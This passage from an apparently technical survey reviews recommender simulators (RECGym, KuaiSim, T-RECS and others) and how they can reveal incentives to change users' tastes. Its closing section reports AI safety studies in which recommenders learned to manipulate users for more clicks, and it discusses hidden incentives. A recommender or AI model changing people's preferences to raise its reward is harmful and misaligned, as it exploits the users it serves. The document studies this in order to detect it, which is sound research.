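RECGym lets an experimenter set the number of users and items, their feature vectors, the session length, the reward type and the amount of noise, and replace the whole user model. By default, the recommender observes the user's tastes without noise. When the experimenter adds noise, the environment still records the true tastes separately, hidden from the recommender, according to SCOPE-RL's *recgym.envs.rec*. This makes it easy to measure how much the user's tastes have changed.

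### The five conditions applied

| Condition | RecSim NG, first use case | SARDINE with influence on | RECGym with the default user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences can change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the recommender shows affects how they change | Yes, through consumed items | Yes, through clicked items | Yes, through every item shown |
| Some preferences yield more reward | Yes, some topics have better items | Only indirectly, since no topic is favoured by design | Yes, those that closely match an item |
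| The reward covers the time after a change | Yes, the whole session | Yes, but heavily discounted in the published experiments | Yes, if the experimenter trains a planner |
| A yardstick other than engagement | None reported | Boredom, which says nothing about lasting tastes | None, but the true tastes are on record |

A variant of SARDINE based on the online comics platform Webtoon comes close to meeting the third condition more fully. Its 669 comics span 16 genres, with many more fantasy and drama titles than sports or history titles. Fantasy fans should be easier to keep clicking than sports fans, so a recommender might gain by turning sports fans into fantasy fans. But Deffayet and colleagues ran this variant with $\omega=1$, which rules out any such change. An experimenter would only need to lower $\omega$ to allow it.

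### A test in a few lines

RECGym allows a small complete test. The following user model, adapted from the documented one, slows the change in tastes and makes some items more rewarding than others:

```python
from recgym.envs import UserModel

class TwoTopicUser(UserModel):
    rate = 0.1           # 0.0 freezes the user's tastes
    value = [1.0, 1.5]   # reward per unit of match, items A and B

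    def user_preference_dynamics(self, state, action, alpha=None):
        return super().user_preference_dynamics(state, action, self.rate)

    def reward_function(self, state, action):
        return self.value[action] * super().reward_function(state, action)
```

Suppose items A and B have nothing in common, and the user starts with a match of 0.90 with A and 0.44 with B. For the same match, B earns half as much again as A, perhaps because it carries more advertising. A myopic recommender shows A, which yields 0.90 at the first step compared with 0.65 for B. The formula above gives the totals for a recommender that always shows the same item:

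| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over 10 steps | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Reward over 20 steps | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Reward over 20 steps with frozen tastes | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| Match with original tastes after 20 steps | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Over 20 steps, B earns more than A when tastes can change and less when they can't, so the gain from B depends on changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test checks for this difference. RECGym's default session of ten steps would not show it, because B overtakes A only at the thirteenth step. The last row shows that, by Dean and Morgenstern's measure, even always showing A moves the user a little, and always showing B moves them much further.

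An experimenter could set up the same comparison in RecSim NG by giving topics different qualities and running the simulation once with dynamic interests and once with static ones. SARDINE already includes the SlateTopK-BoredInf environment and its frozen counterpart, but the experimenter would have to make some topics more rewarding than others.

Like the SlateQ environment, the three platforms have no separate variable for how much an item benefits the user. They also lack a rate of taste change estimated from real people, and the result depends heavily on that rate. With RECGym's default $\alpha$ of 1, always showing B overtakes always showing A at the third step instead of the thirteenth.

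## How do KuaiSim and other simulators model users who leave and come back?

In most of the simulators described so far, a user who leaves never returns, and the program brings in another. SARDINE's bored users return, but always after five steps. KuaiSim, from the video company Kuaishou and City University of Hong Kong, models the time between visits, and its users come back sooner when the recommendations are good.

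KuaiSim represents each user with a fixed profile and a growing history of what they saw and how they responded, but has no variable for tastes. The history affects later responses, so a recommender can change a simulated user's behaviour through what it adds to the history. It is much less clear whether a real person would change in the same way.

### Why return visits are hard to learn from

Retention determines how many people use a service each day, which *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) calls the core value of a short-video app. Retention can also reveal problems that clicks don't. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of addictive content that gets many clicks at first but soon loses its appeal.

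Return visits are late and sparse, as at Pinterest, and according to Cai and colleagues, events outside the app also affect when people come back. So do the day of the week and the user's habits, since someone who opens the app every day will probably return tomorrow whatever it shows today. The delay also makes training unstable, because the policy may have changed a lot by the time the user returns. Liu and colleagues point out that a user who saw one relevant video and one irrelevant one may well come back, and both videos then share the credit for the return.

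Data on whether users return are noisy, so small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose 30 percent of users come back the next day and a better policy would raise that to 31 percent. An experiment needs about 33,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A simulator can easily generate that many users, but they return only for the reasons its developers built in.

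### KuaiSim's three modules

*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its simulator on KuaiRand, a collection of Kuaishou logs covering 27,077 users, 7,551 videos and about 1.4 million interactions. It treats each day's activity as one session. The simulator draws a real user's profile and history from the data, simulates a number of sessions for that user, and then draws another user.

The first module generates immediate responses to a slate. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, summarises the profile $U$ and the history $H_{t-1}$. The program joins this summary to the profile to form the user's state $s_t$, and a second network converts the state into a set of weights $w$. How well the weights match the items on the slate $A_t$ determines the likelihood of each response $y$:

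$$h_t=\text{Transformer}(U,H_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=(h_t,U),\qquad p(y\mid s_t)=w(s_t)\cdot A_t-\rho\,\text{corr}(A_t)$$

The last term makes positive responses less likely for items that resemble others on the slate. Each click, long view, like, comment, follow or forward adds 1 to the reward, and each "hate" response subtracts 1.

The second module determines when the session ends. The user starts with 5 to 30 units of patience, depending on the experimenter's settings, and leaves when it falls to 1. Zhao and colleagues describe the loss of patience inconsistently. In their text, poor recommendations exhaust it faster. Their printed algorithm subtracts the reward from patience, so good recommendations exhaust it faster and a slate the user hates restores some. In their appendix, they set the rate of decrease to 1 and don't mention the reward.

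The choice of rule changes what a planner would learn. With 20 units and a constant loss of 1, every session lasts 19 slates. If the program subtracts the reward instead, a session lasts 28 slates at an average reward of 0.7 and 38 slates at 0.5. The recommender could then prolong sessions by showing worse videos, but the total reward would be about 19 almost regardless of what it showed.

The published results fit the text best. Zhao and colleagues trained five reinforcement learning programs to maximise reward within a session, and sessions were longer where the average reward was higher, lasting 14.02 steps at an average reward of 0.595 and 14.98 steps at 0.690. The printed algorithm would have made the higher-reward sessions shorter, and a constant loss would have made both the same length. But Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, modified this module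 "to make session length depend on the responses", which suggests that it did not in the version they started from. Interpreting session lengths from a copy of KuaiSim therefore depends on knowing which rule that copy uses.

The third module determines when the user comes back. It first calculates the probability of a return on the next day:

$$p_{\text{ret}}=b_u+\lambda_1 r_t+\lambda_2 b$$

The developers tune the global term $b$, which is the same for everyone, to match the logs. A neural network calculates the personal term $b_u$ from the user's state, because some people use the app daily and others every few weeks. The response term depends on $r_t$, the reward from the last slate before the user left. Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.75. As written, the formula would add 1 to the probability for a reward of 2, so the program presumably averages the reward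 over the slate or caps the result.

The probability that the user returns on day $d$ then follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(d)=(1-p_{\text{ret}})^{d-1}\,p_{\text{ret}}$$

If $p_{\text{ret}}$ is 0.3, the user has a 30 percent chance of returning on the next day, 21 percent on the second and 14.7 percent on the third. The chance of returning within three days is therefore 65.7 percent, and the average wait is 3.3 days. The distribution of gaps between sessions in KuaiRand has roughly this shape. Because the daily return probability is constant, a user who has been away for a week is as likely to return tomorrow as one who left today.

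Zhao and colleagues limit the time between sessions to ten days because longer gaps are very rare in the logs. But a gap exists only if the user came back, so people who gave up the app are missing from that count. In the simulator, every user comes back, and the worst a recommender can do is delay their return until the tenth day.

### RLUR and the retention benchmark

RLUR, the method that Cai and colleagues developed for Kuaishou, learns from return visits. It doesn't choose videos directly. Other models predict how likely the user is to watch, like or share each video, and RLUR chooses eight weights for combining these predictions. The app then shows the six videos with the highest totals. RLUR tries to minimise

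$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the wait after session $i$. The discount applies between sessions but not within them, so early slates in a long session can still get full credit for the user's return.

To reduce noise in how long users take to return, RLUR divides each wait by a predicted wait. It trains separate policies for more and less active users because their habits differ. To keep training stable, it gives less weight to data that differs too much from what the current policy would do. It also uses users' immediate responses as a reward, since these arrive before the user returns.

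The next table shows the average number of days until users return. It includes the KuaiSim benchmark's comparison of RLUR with CEM, which tries many settings and concentrates on the best ones, and with TD3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. It also includes results from two closely related experiments. Cai and colleagues used an earlier simulator with the same three modules, also built on KuaiRand. Liu and colleagues used KuaiSim to test GFN4Retention, which spreads the credit for a return visit over the session's slates.

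| Method | Cai and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 3.573 | 1.889 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 3.556 | 2.382 |
| RLUR | 1.892 | 3.481 | 1.786 |
| GFN4Retention | | | 1.496 |

In the KuaiSim benchmark, RLUR brought users back about two hours sooner than CEM. RLUR beat both CEM and TD3 in all three experiments, but the time users took to return under RLUR ranged from 1.8 to 3.5 days. TD3 was slightly better than CEM in two experiments and much worse in the third. The simulator's settings evidently affect return times more than the choice of method does, so return times are only comparable within one experiment.

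Cai and colleagues also tested a simplified RLUR at two discount factors. Users returned after 2.001 days on average when it counted only the next wait, and after 1.961 days when it also counted later waits ($\gamma=0.9$). This suggests that what the recommender shows in one session can affect how soon users return after later sessions. In a simulator like this, the user's profile never changes, so the effect would have to pass through the user's history.

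On the live app, RLUR increased app opens by 0.45 percent and next-day retention by 0.053 percent compared with CEM. GFN4Retention, which Liu and colleagues deployed in an early ranking stage, raised next-day retention by 0.015 percent overall and by 0.069 percent among less active users. Even gains this small are statistically significant on platforms of this size.

### Other rules for leaving

Other researchers have given simulated users different reasons to leave. In RecSim NG's satisfaction model, dissatisfied users more often pick nothing. Stavinova and colleagues also list Accordion (2021), a trainable simulator that models users' visits over time.

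*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) adds a boredom rule to KuaiSim. A session lasts at most 20 slates, and it gets one slate shorter each time consecutive slates repeat a category. If every slate repeats a category, the session ends after 11 slates. HAC, one of the standard algorithms the paper tests, scored 11.000 with no variation on one dataset, so it must have repeated a category every time.

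In Xia and colleagues' own method, a language model chooses the categories and a reinforcement learning program then chooses the videos. Sessions with it on the same dataset lasted 16.4 slates. It got fewer clicks per slate than TD3 (0.637 against 0.800) but more per session (10.5 against 8.8). The method handles the boredom rule well, but the researchers wrote that rule themselves, so the result is not evidence that real people leave when categories repeat.

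In Si and Wei's version of KuaiSim, a slate uses up less patience if the user responds positively to at least one item. In one of their settings, a successful slate uses 0.4 units and a failed one uses 2. A user who starts with 20 units and leaves when fewer than 1 remain would stay for 48 slates if all succeed and 10 if all fail. Since one positive response is enough, the recommender has an incentive to cover several possible interests on each slate instead of showing many versions of its best guess.

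*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) simulates Pinterest users with a network trained on 700 million video sessions. The network predicts whether the user will watch, save or hide a video, or exit, based on a summary of the user's interests, the video, and the most recent videos and the user's responses to them. The simulated user leaves when the predicted probability of exit passes a threshold. This rule can capture any reason for leaving that appears in the logs, but it is harder to interpret than a patience variable.

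Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a recommender in the RecoMind simulator and tested it on 40 million real users. Compared with a myopic policy that showed the videos people were most likely to save, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and sessions with at least ten interactions by 4.71 percent. RecoMind ends its simulation when the user exits, so it can't be used to study return visits.

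*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) presents a simulator of health messages in which users can leave permanently. A user's risk of dropping out falls by a fixed proportion after a well-chosen message and rises by a fixed amount after a badly chosen one. The user quits when the risk reaches 1. The program can also send nothing, which leaves the risk unchanged. KuaiSim has no equivalent of permanent departure or of sending nothing.

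### Can a KuaiSim user's tastes change?

After each slate, KuaiSim adds the items and the user's responses to the history, and the transformer processes the updated history before the next slate. A user who has just clicked several cooking videos may therefore respond differently to another one, even though their profile has not changed.

KuaiSim meets some of the five conditions. Recommendations can change how the user responds, a retention reward covers the time after the change, and some histories probably lead to more engagement than others. But KuaiSim has no separate variable for tastes, so an experimenter can't tell whether a change in clicks represents a new interest. Engagement and return visits are also the only measures for judging the results.

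The incentive to change users may also be weak when the reward is clicks. Si and Wei found that the simulator's click responses varied little from user to user, while likes were more sensitive to preferences. If nearly everyone clicks at the same rate, a recommender gains few extra clicks by making one user resemble another.

### History as evidence and history as cause

A click can reveal an existing taste or help create a new one, and the two cases can leave identical records. Suppose that nobody's tastes ever change and that 20 percent of users are chess fans, who click on a chess video with probability 0.6, while everyone else clicks with probability 0.1. The average probability of a click on the first chess video is 0.20. Of those who click, 60 percent are fans, so their average click probability for the next chess video is 0.40. For those who don't click on the first, it is 0.15.

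Now suppose all users start with the same click probability of 0.20. Clicking on the first video makes them keener on chess and raises the probability to 0.40, while passing over it lowers the probability to 0.15. In both populations, 8 percent of users click on both videos, and every other combination of responses is also as common in one population as in the other. If the click probability changed suitably after each further video, the two populations' records would match however long they ran.

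A model trained to predict responses from history would learn to make the same predictions from either population, and no amount of such data would show which population it came from. But a simulated user has no hidden identity as a chess fan. A chance click raises the simulated user's later click probability, so the simulator behaves like the second population even if its data came from the first.

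The problem gets worse when the old recommender knew something that the model doesn't. Suppose tastes are fixed again, and the old recommender identified most fans from their searches. It showed a chess video to 90 percent of fans and 10 percent of other users. Later, the app shows everyone a chess video as a test:

| Users | Share who are fans | Click rate on the test video |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an earlier chess video | 69% | 45% |
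| Did not see one | 3% | 11% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% |

A model fitted to these records would predict about four times as many clicks from users with an earlier chess video in their history. In the simulator, a recommender that showed everyone a chess video first would then get a click rate of about 45 percent. With real users it would get 20 percent, because seeing the video doesn't make anyone a fan. A planner trained in the simulator could therefore learn to show people chess videos to make them fans, even though their tastes can't change.

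A model fitted to the records could also miss a real influence on tastes if the old recommender showed everyone a similar mix of videos.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need histories that don't depend on what users already liked. KuaiRand helps somewhat, because Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds 1,186,059 times, about 43 times per user. Researchers could compare users who happened to get more chess videos with users who got fewer. But if 5 percent of the random videos were about chess, a typical user would get only two, so the comparison might show the effect of one or two chess videos but not of a month of them.

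The data behind KuaiSim also includes at least 250,000 interactions with videos that the ordinary recommender chose, rather than videos inserted at random. The recommender may have used information about the user that KuaiSim's model doesn't have.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports that its simulator predicted engagement better as the user history grew from 10 to 150. This improvement doesn't establish whether users' tastes were fixed or formed by their experiences, because a longer history may provide more evidence of fixed tastes or contain more of the experiences that formed them.

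The same ambiguity affects return visits, because KuaiSim calculates the personal term $b_u$ from a state that includes the user's history. Suppose daily users watch a lot of serial dramas, and the network has learned to associate such histories with frequent visits. A recommender could then bring simulated users back sooner by filling their histories with serial dramas. Among real people, the dramas might cause daily visits, or daily users might have more time to follow them.

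An experimenter can check whether a policy gains from changing users' histories. This requires a copy of KuaiSim in which the response and return modules always use the user's original history, while the recommender still sees the updated one. The experimenter can then apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test to the original and the copy. Even a clear difference between the policies wouldn't show whether real people's tastes can change in that way.

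### What a retention reward can teach when tastes stay fixed

A retention reward can teach a recommender strategies other than serving users well. In KuaiSim's printed algorithm, the response term in the return probability depends only on the last slate. With $\lambda_1=0.5$, raising that slate's reward from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.2 to the probability that the user returns the next day. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average wait falls from 3.3 days to 2. A recommender that can predict when the user will run out of patience therefore gains by saving its best videos for the end, even if the rest of the session is worse.

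A recommender rewarded only for return visits may also learn very little. When Liu and colleagues removed immediate responses from GFN4Retention's reward, its click rate in KuaiSim fell by 45 percent and users took 4.7 percent longer to return. Immediate responses evidently help a recommender learn what brings people back. GFN4Retention and RLUR both use them, so optimising for retention in this way doesn't remove whatever incentives come from rewarding engagement.

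A recommender can also exploit lapses of self-control. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user who only sometimes stops to consider whether to stay. After each item, the user carries on without thinking with probability $p$, and otherwise decides whether to continue until the next moment of reflection. In one version of the model, the content gets less valuable as the session goes on. The user then chooses to stay at time $t$ if

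$$\frac{\bar v\,\gamma^{t}}{1-\gamma p}\;\ge\;\frac{W}{1-p}$$

where $\bar v$ is the value of the content at the start, $W$ is the value of doing something else for the same time, and $\gamma$ here sets how quickly the content loses value.

Suppose the content is worth twice the alternative at first and loses 5 percent of its value with each item. A user who reflects after every item ($p=0$) leaves after 14, when the next item is no longer worth the time. At $p=0.95$ the user stays for 20 items on average. At $p=0.96$ the user expects to stay so long that opening the app isn't worth it. A recommender rewarded for session length would therefore gain from showing more absorbing content, and adding a reward for retention would give it a reason to stop just short of driving the user away.

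The user's tastes stay the same, so a test for preference change would not detect this strategy. KuaiSim could not reveal it either, because its return formula has no term for regret about staying too long.

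## How do T-RECS and similar toolkits simulate effects on whole populations of users?

T-RECS, a Python library from Princeton University, runs a recommendation algorithm on a whole population of simulated users and records how their behaviour changes. RecSim, KuaiSim and most of the other platforms described so far help researchers find the policy that earns the highest reward. With T-RECS, the experimenter chooses the algorithm in advance and studies its effects on users and content suppliers. Such simulations can reveal harm that no policy was optimised to cause, and they can measure how far an algorithm shifts users' tastes. To reveal an incentive to shift those tastes, they also need a recommender that learns from later rewards.

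### Populations built from simple rules

T-RECS is an agent-based simulation, in which each simulated person follows simple rules and the experimenter observes what they produce together. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, where residents prefer to live near people like themselves. Hardly anything else in the model resembles a real city, but it showed that this preference alone can be enough to segregate an area.

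Before building the T-RECS library, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and the spread of opinions. Twelve of the research teams had written their own software, and the studies used different measures, so conflicting results were hard to compare. T-RECS gives researchers a common set of parts for building simulations.

### True and predicted tastes

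T-RECS stores each user's tastes twice. The true profile, a list of numbers with one for each attribute of the items, determines what the user chooses. The predicted profile is the algorithm's estimate, and it determines what the algorithm shows. If $U$ contains the true profiles, $\hat U$ the predicted ones and $I$ the attributes of the items, the true and predicted scores are by default

$$S=U I,\qquad \hat S=\hat U I$$

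At each step, the algorithm shows each user the items with the highest predicted scores, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in. The user consumes whichever of these items has the highest true score. The algorithm then records the choice and may retrain to update its predictions. A content-filtering algorithm estimates each user's profile from the attributes of the items they consumed, while a popularity algorithm only counts how often people consumed each item and gives everyone the same list. A run can begin with a phase of random recommendations, which gives the algorithm data to learn from.

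Users in T-RECS stay for the whole run, unlike those in KuaiSim, who leave and return. By default, each T-RECS user must consume exactly one item from the slate at each step.

The library's *Metrics* page lists the built-in statistics. One is the Jaccard similarity of two users' consumption, the number of items both consumed divided by the number that either consumed. If two users have each consumed four items and share two, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Others measure how widely consumption spreads over the catalogue, how varied the slates are, and how far the predicted scores are from the true ones. None compares a user's true profile with the one they started with, but T-RECS can save the true profiles at every step, so an experimenter can easily add this comparison.

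### One step of drift

By default, a user's true profile never changes. According to *Components*, the library's page on users and items, the setting called "drift" is 0 unless the experimenter raises it, to at most 1. Each item the user consumes then rotates the profile towards the item by that fraction of the angle between them. For a profile $u$ and an item $i$ of length 1, at an angle $\theta$, with drift $\delta$, the rule is

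$$u\leftarrow\frac{\sin((1-\delta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u+\frac{\sin(\delta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,i$$

*Bubble Bursting Implementations and Dynamics in Recommender Systems*, a student project by Thantu and Wiedenhaupt at Columbia University, sets drift to 0.10. Suppose a user's profile is 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for chess, and the user watches a video that is purely about chess. The angle between the profile and the video is 53.1 degrees, so the profile rotates a tenth of that angle, or 5.3 degrees, toward the video and becomes 0.74 for cooking and 0.67 for chess. After ten such videos, it is 0.32 for cooking and 0.95 for chess.

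Items further from the user's tastes move the user's profile more. An item that has nothing in common with the user has no effect in RECGym, but in T-RECS with this setting it rotates the profile by nine degrees. The user doesn't have to like the item. It only has to be the best one on the slate, so a recommender that shows only chess videos will move everyone towards chess.

The order of the slate can matter too. Real people pay more attention to the top of a list, and T-RECS can represent this by multiplying each item's score by its rank raised to a power $\alpha$:

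$$\text{choice}=\arg\max_i\;\text{rank}(i)^{\alpha}\,S_{u,i}$$

The default of $\alpha=0$ makes the order irrelevant. Thantu and Wiedenhaupt set $\alpha=-0.8$, at which an item in second place keeps 57 percent of its score and an item in tenth place keeps 16 percent. Suppose the chess video is first, with a score of 0.60, and a perfect match for the user is second, with a score of 1. The second item's score falls to 0.57, so the user picks the chess video and drifts towards chess. With $\alpha=0$, the same user would have picked the perfect match and not drifted. Limited attention thus lets the recommender influence tastes even when the slate contains a better match.

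### A feedback loop with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) studied what happens when an algorithm learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in T-RECS from the published description and ran each algorithm 400 times.

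The simulation has 100 users and lasts 100 steps, with ten new items arriving at each step. Users know only roughly how much they will enjoy an item, pay more attention to the top of the list, and never consume the same item twice. Lucherini and colleagues tested four common methods: popularity, content filtering, matrix factorisation (which infers hidden features of users and items from consumption patterns) and social filtering (which relies on the preferences of a user's contacts). For comparison, they included random recommendations and an "ideal" recommender that knows how much each user would enjoy each item. The algorithms either trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, or retrained at every step after the first ten.

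The ordinary algorithms made the consumption of similar users overlap more than the ideal recommender did. The excess was small when the algorithms trained once and much larger when they kept retraining. Retraining creates a feedback loop. When the algorithm shows an item to many people, many choose it. Those choices raise the item's predicted score, so the algorithm shows it to even more people.

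Users' true tastes stayed fixed throughout, and no algorithm was designed to make users alike, but their behaviour still became more alike than their tastes warranted. This kind of homogenisation harms users without changing their preferences.

### How one line of code reversed the result

Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's behaviour overlapped with that of the user the algorithm considered most similar. While rebuilding the experiment, Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line of code. With that pairing, the ideal recommender homogenised behaviour more than content filtering and matrix factorisation did, and far more than random recommendations did.

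Winecoff and colleagues consider both measures reasonable, but the original is better for detecting an algorithm that treats people with different tastes as alike. It compares users whom the algorithm classifies as similar. These users get similar lists, so their consumption overlaps even if their tastes differ. The other measure compares users with the same tastes. They should consume many of the same items, so a high overlap may just mean that the recommendations are good.

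Homogenisation can also mean that a single user's consumption narrows over time. Winecoff and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar in which recommendations prevented this narrowing but made users more like each other. Whether recommenders "create filter bubbles" can therefore depend on which of these effects the phrase refers to.

Homogenisation in either sense does not show whether tastes have changed. Chaney and colleagues found homogenisation with fixed tastes, and tastes can also change without homogenisation. If the tastes of two users rotate by 30 degrees in the same direction, they remain exactly as similar as before, so a measure that compares users with each other would not detect the change.

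Thantu and Wiedenhaupt let tastes drift in a T-RECS population based on 943 users' ratings of 1,623 films. They relied mostly on measures that compare users with each other or describe the recommendations. Their clearest result is that viewing was more concentrated when the recommender could repeat films and users could watch them again. When this recommender retrained at every step, one film received 4,770 of roughly 94,000 viewings. The most-watched film under the standard recommender, which could not repeat films, received 527.

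### Sharing and creators

The second study that Lucherini and colleagues reproduced, by Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), models how content spreads on Twitter and includes no recommender. Each user who shares an item passes it to each contact with a fixed probability, and nobody shares the same item twice. Lucherini and colleagues ran about 2.1 million simulations on networks of a million users. At the settings that best matched Twitter, about one item in a thousand reached 100 users or more, as in the original. The only thing that changes about a user is whether they have shared an item, so the model includes no tastes that anyone could influence.

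The third experiment was new. Its users had fixed tastes and were nearly the same as those in the Chaney replication, but its items came from creators who adapted. Unlike RecSim NG's providers, who changed how much they produced, these creators shifted what they produced towards whichever of their items people had just consumed. Over 500 steps, each creator's output narrowed under all six algorithms, including random recommendations, and it narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. The narrowing under random recommendations must come from the creators' response to feedback, so only the difference between algorithms reflects the recommender.

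Lucherini and colleagues also suggest that users' behaviour became more alike as the creators narrowed. But the measure they cite, the average distance between what two users consumed, went up, which suggests that it became less alike.

### Separating the recommender's influence from users' preferences

Researchers have used several other simulations to study how much of a change in consumption comes from the recommender. SIREN, which Bountouridis and colleagues presented in 2019, simulates readers of online news. In *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) trace SIREN's ideas to a 2009 model by Fleder and Hosanagar, in which recommendations could make sales less diverse by reinforcing the popularity of existing products. Researchers can use SIREN to compare how algorithms affect the diversity of what people read, including how often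 they come across little-read or unexpected articles. SIREN also represents drift in readers' interests but, as with RecSim NG's providers, a narrower selection of articles does not by itself show that those interests have changed.

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) uses a food recommender to illustrate the same problem. If users eat a lot of dessert, the recommender may be causing this or only reflecting what they like. In the paper's simulations, bias towards popular items changed considerably over time and depended on users' preferences as well as on the recommender.

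A simulator makes it easy to separate the effect of users' preferences from that of the recommender, because the experimenter can show the same users random menus. Suppose desserts make up 20 percent of a catalogue, and users choose them 35 percent of the time from random menus and 50 percent of the time after a month with the recommender. Preferences account for the first 15 percentage points above the catalogue's share, and the recommender accounts for the other 15. To find out whether the recommender has changed users' tastes, the experimenter can then return them to random menus. If they now choose desserts 42 percent of the time, and a control group that never had the recommender still chooses them 35 percent of the time, about half of the recommender's effect comes from changed tastes and the rest from the menus it showed.

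*Algorithmic Drift* (2024) proposes two measures of whether and how far a recommender moves users away from their initial preferences. The simulated users start with different preferences, and the recommendations determine how likely they are to move from one category of items to another. Users can also ignore the recommendations entirely, so an experimenter can check whether a shift depends on users doing whatever the recommender suggests. T-RECS assumes by default that they do, by making every user consume something.

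Ratings can be an unreliable guide to changes in users' tastes. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) describes a framework in which users have limited lifespans and only sometimes rate what they consume. The framework keeps users' true preferences separate from the feedback they submit, since the two can diverge. Ghanem and colleagues describe an agent-based study by Zhou and colleagues (2021) in which the predicted or average ratings that the system displayed biased users' own ratings, so the data it learned from became less accurate over time. Such a system could appear to have changed people's tastes when it had changed only the ratings they gave.

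All of these results also depend on how the simulated users choose. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) questions the common practice of giving every user the same choice model. In T-RECS, an experimenter can replace the default choice model with one in which each item's appeal shrinks as the total appeal of the slate grows, so random noise has more influence on the choice between several good items. But using this model for the whole population still assumes that everyone chooses in the same way.

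### Adding a learner

The simulation by Ghanem and colleagues addresses the question of incentives most directly because it compares recommendation strategies by their cumulative profit. Some items earn the provider more than others, and consumers don't know which. Poor recommendations lower consumers' trust, which makes them less likely to accept the next one. Consumers also share their experiences on social media, which affects other consumers. Strategies that favoured profit earned much more in the short run. In the long run, the best strategy put more weight on what consumers wanted but still took profit into account, and it earned about 20 percent more than strategies that considered only one of the two.

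This simulation tracks changes in trust but not in tastes, and the researchers wrote the strategies themselves. It shows which of those strategies performs best, but not what a recommender would learn to do if it were free to choose any strategy.

T-RECS has the opposite limitation, since tastes can change but nothing rewards the algorithm for changing them. Suppose 60 users like only cooking, while the other 40 have tastes at an angle of 60 degrees to it, so their match with cooking videos is 0.50. A popularity algorithm shows everyone cooking videos. With drift at 0.10, ten steps raise the minority's match with cooking to 0.93 and lower their match with their original tastes from 1 to 0.78. Showing each user the closest match would have left all 100 unchanged. The shift did not bring the popularity algorithm any more choices, because T-RECS users always choose something, so any algorithm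 would have received 100 choices per step.

To study incentives, an experimenter would have to replace the popularity algorithm with a learner that maximises a reward over many steps. The reward would also have to vary with what users want. One could let users decline the whole slate and count clicks, or borrow the idea of unequal profits from Ghanem and colleagues. Suppose that, as in the RECGym test, one kind of item earns half as much again as the other for the same match, in this case cooking videos. The table gives the total reward from one minority user:

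| Steps | Only videos that suit the user | Only cooking videos, drift 0.10 | Only cooking videos, drift 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.87 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.09 | 4.50 |

As in RECGym, the gain depends on changing the user, and here it appears at the sixth step. Setting drift to 0 gives the frozen copy needed for Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, and the saved profiles would show how much the learner had changed each user.

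## What did environments built to expose manipulation incentives find?

AI safety researchers have built several small environments in which a recommender can gain by changing its users, and in most of them it learned to do so. One recommender showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which made them click more often on left-wing posts later. Another, trained only to predict the next click, changed its users more once a second training process began selecting among copies of it. In both cases the researchers had built the effect on users into the environment. In an environment where users with changed opinions clicked no more than anyone else, a recommender rewarded for clicks shifted opinions only a little.

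Researchers built new environments partly because a negative result on an existing platform would have been hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because its network is too small, its training is too short or it is unlucky. They wanted environments so simple that any learner able to respond to the incentive would do so. Other researchers needed a model based on a particular theory of how opinions change. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) borrowed ideas from RecSim and RecoGym but wrote a new model of political belief.

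### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a program's incoming data that the program caused. A recommender can cause one by changing who visits or what visitors like. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour however long it trained, and revealed if it would. A myopic recommender normally has a hidden incentive to change its users, because its training never credits a recommendation with later clicks. Designers can also hide incentives on purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes optimising a system with a deliberately inaccurate model, in which the system's outputs do not affect parts of the user's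 state. But a harmless-looking change to the training method may reveal the incentive.

To test for this, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a game against its past self, choosing at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
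| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

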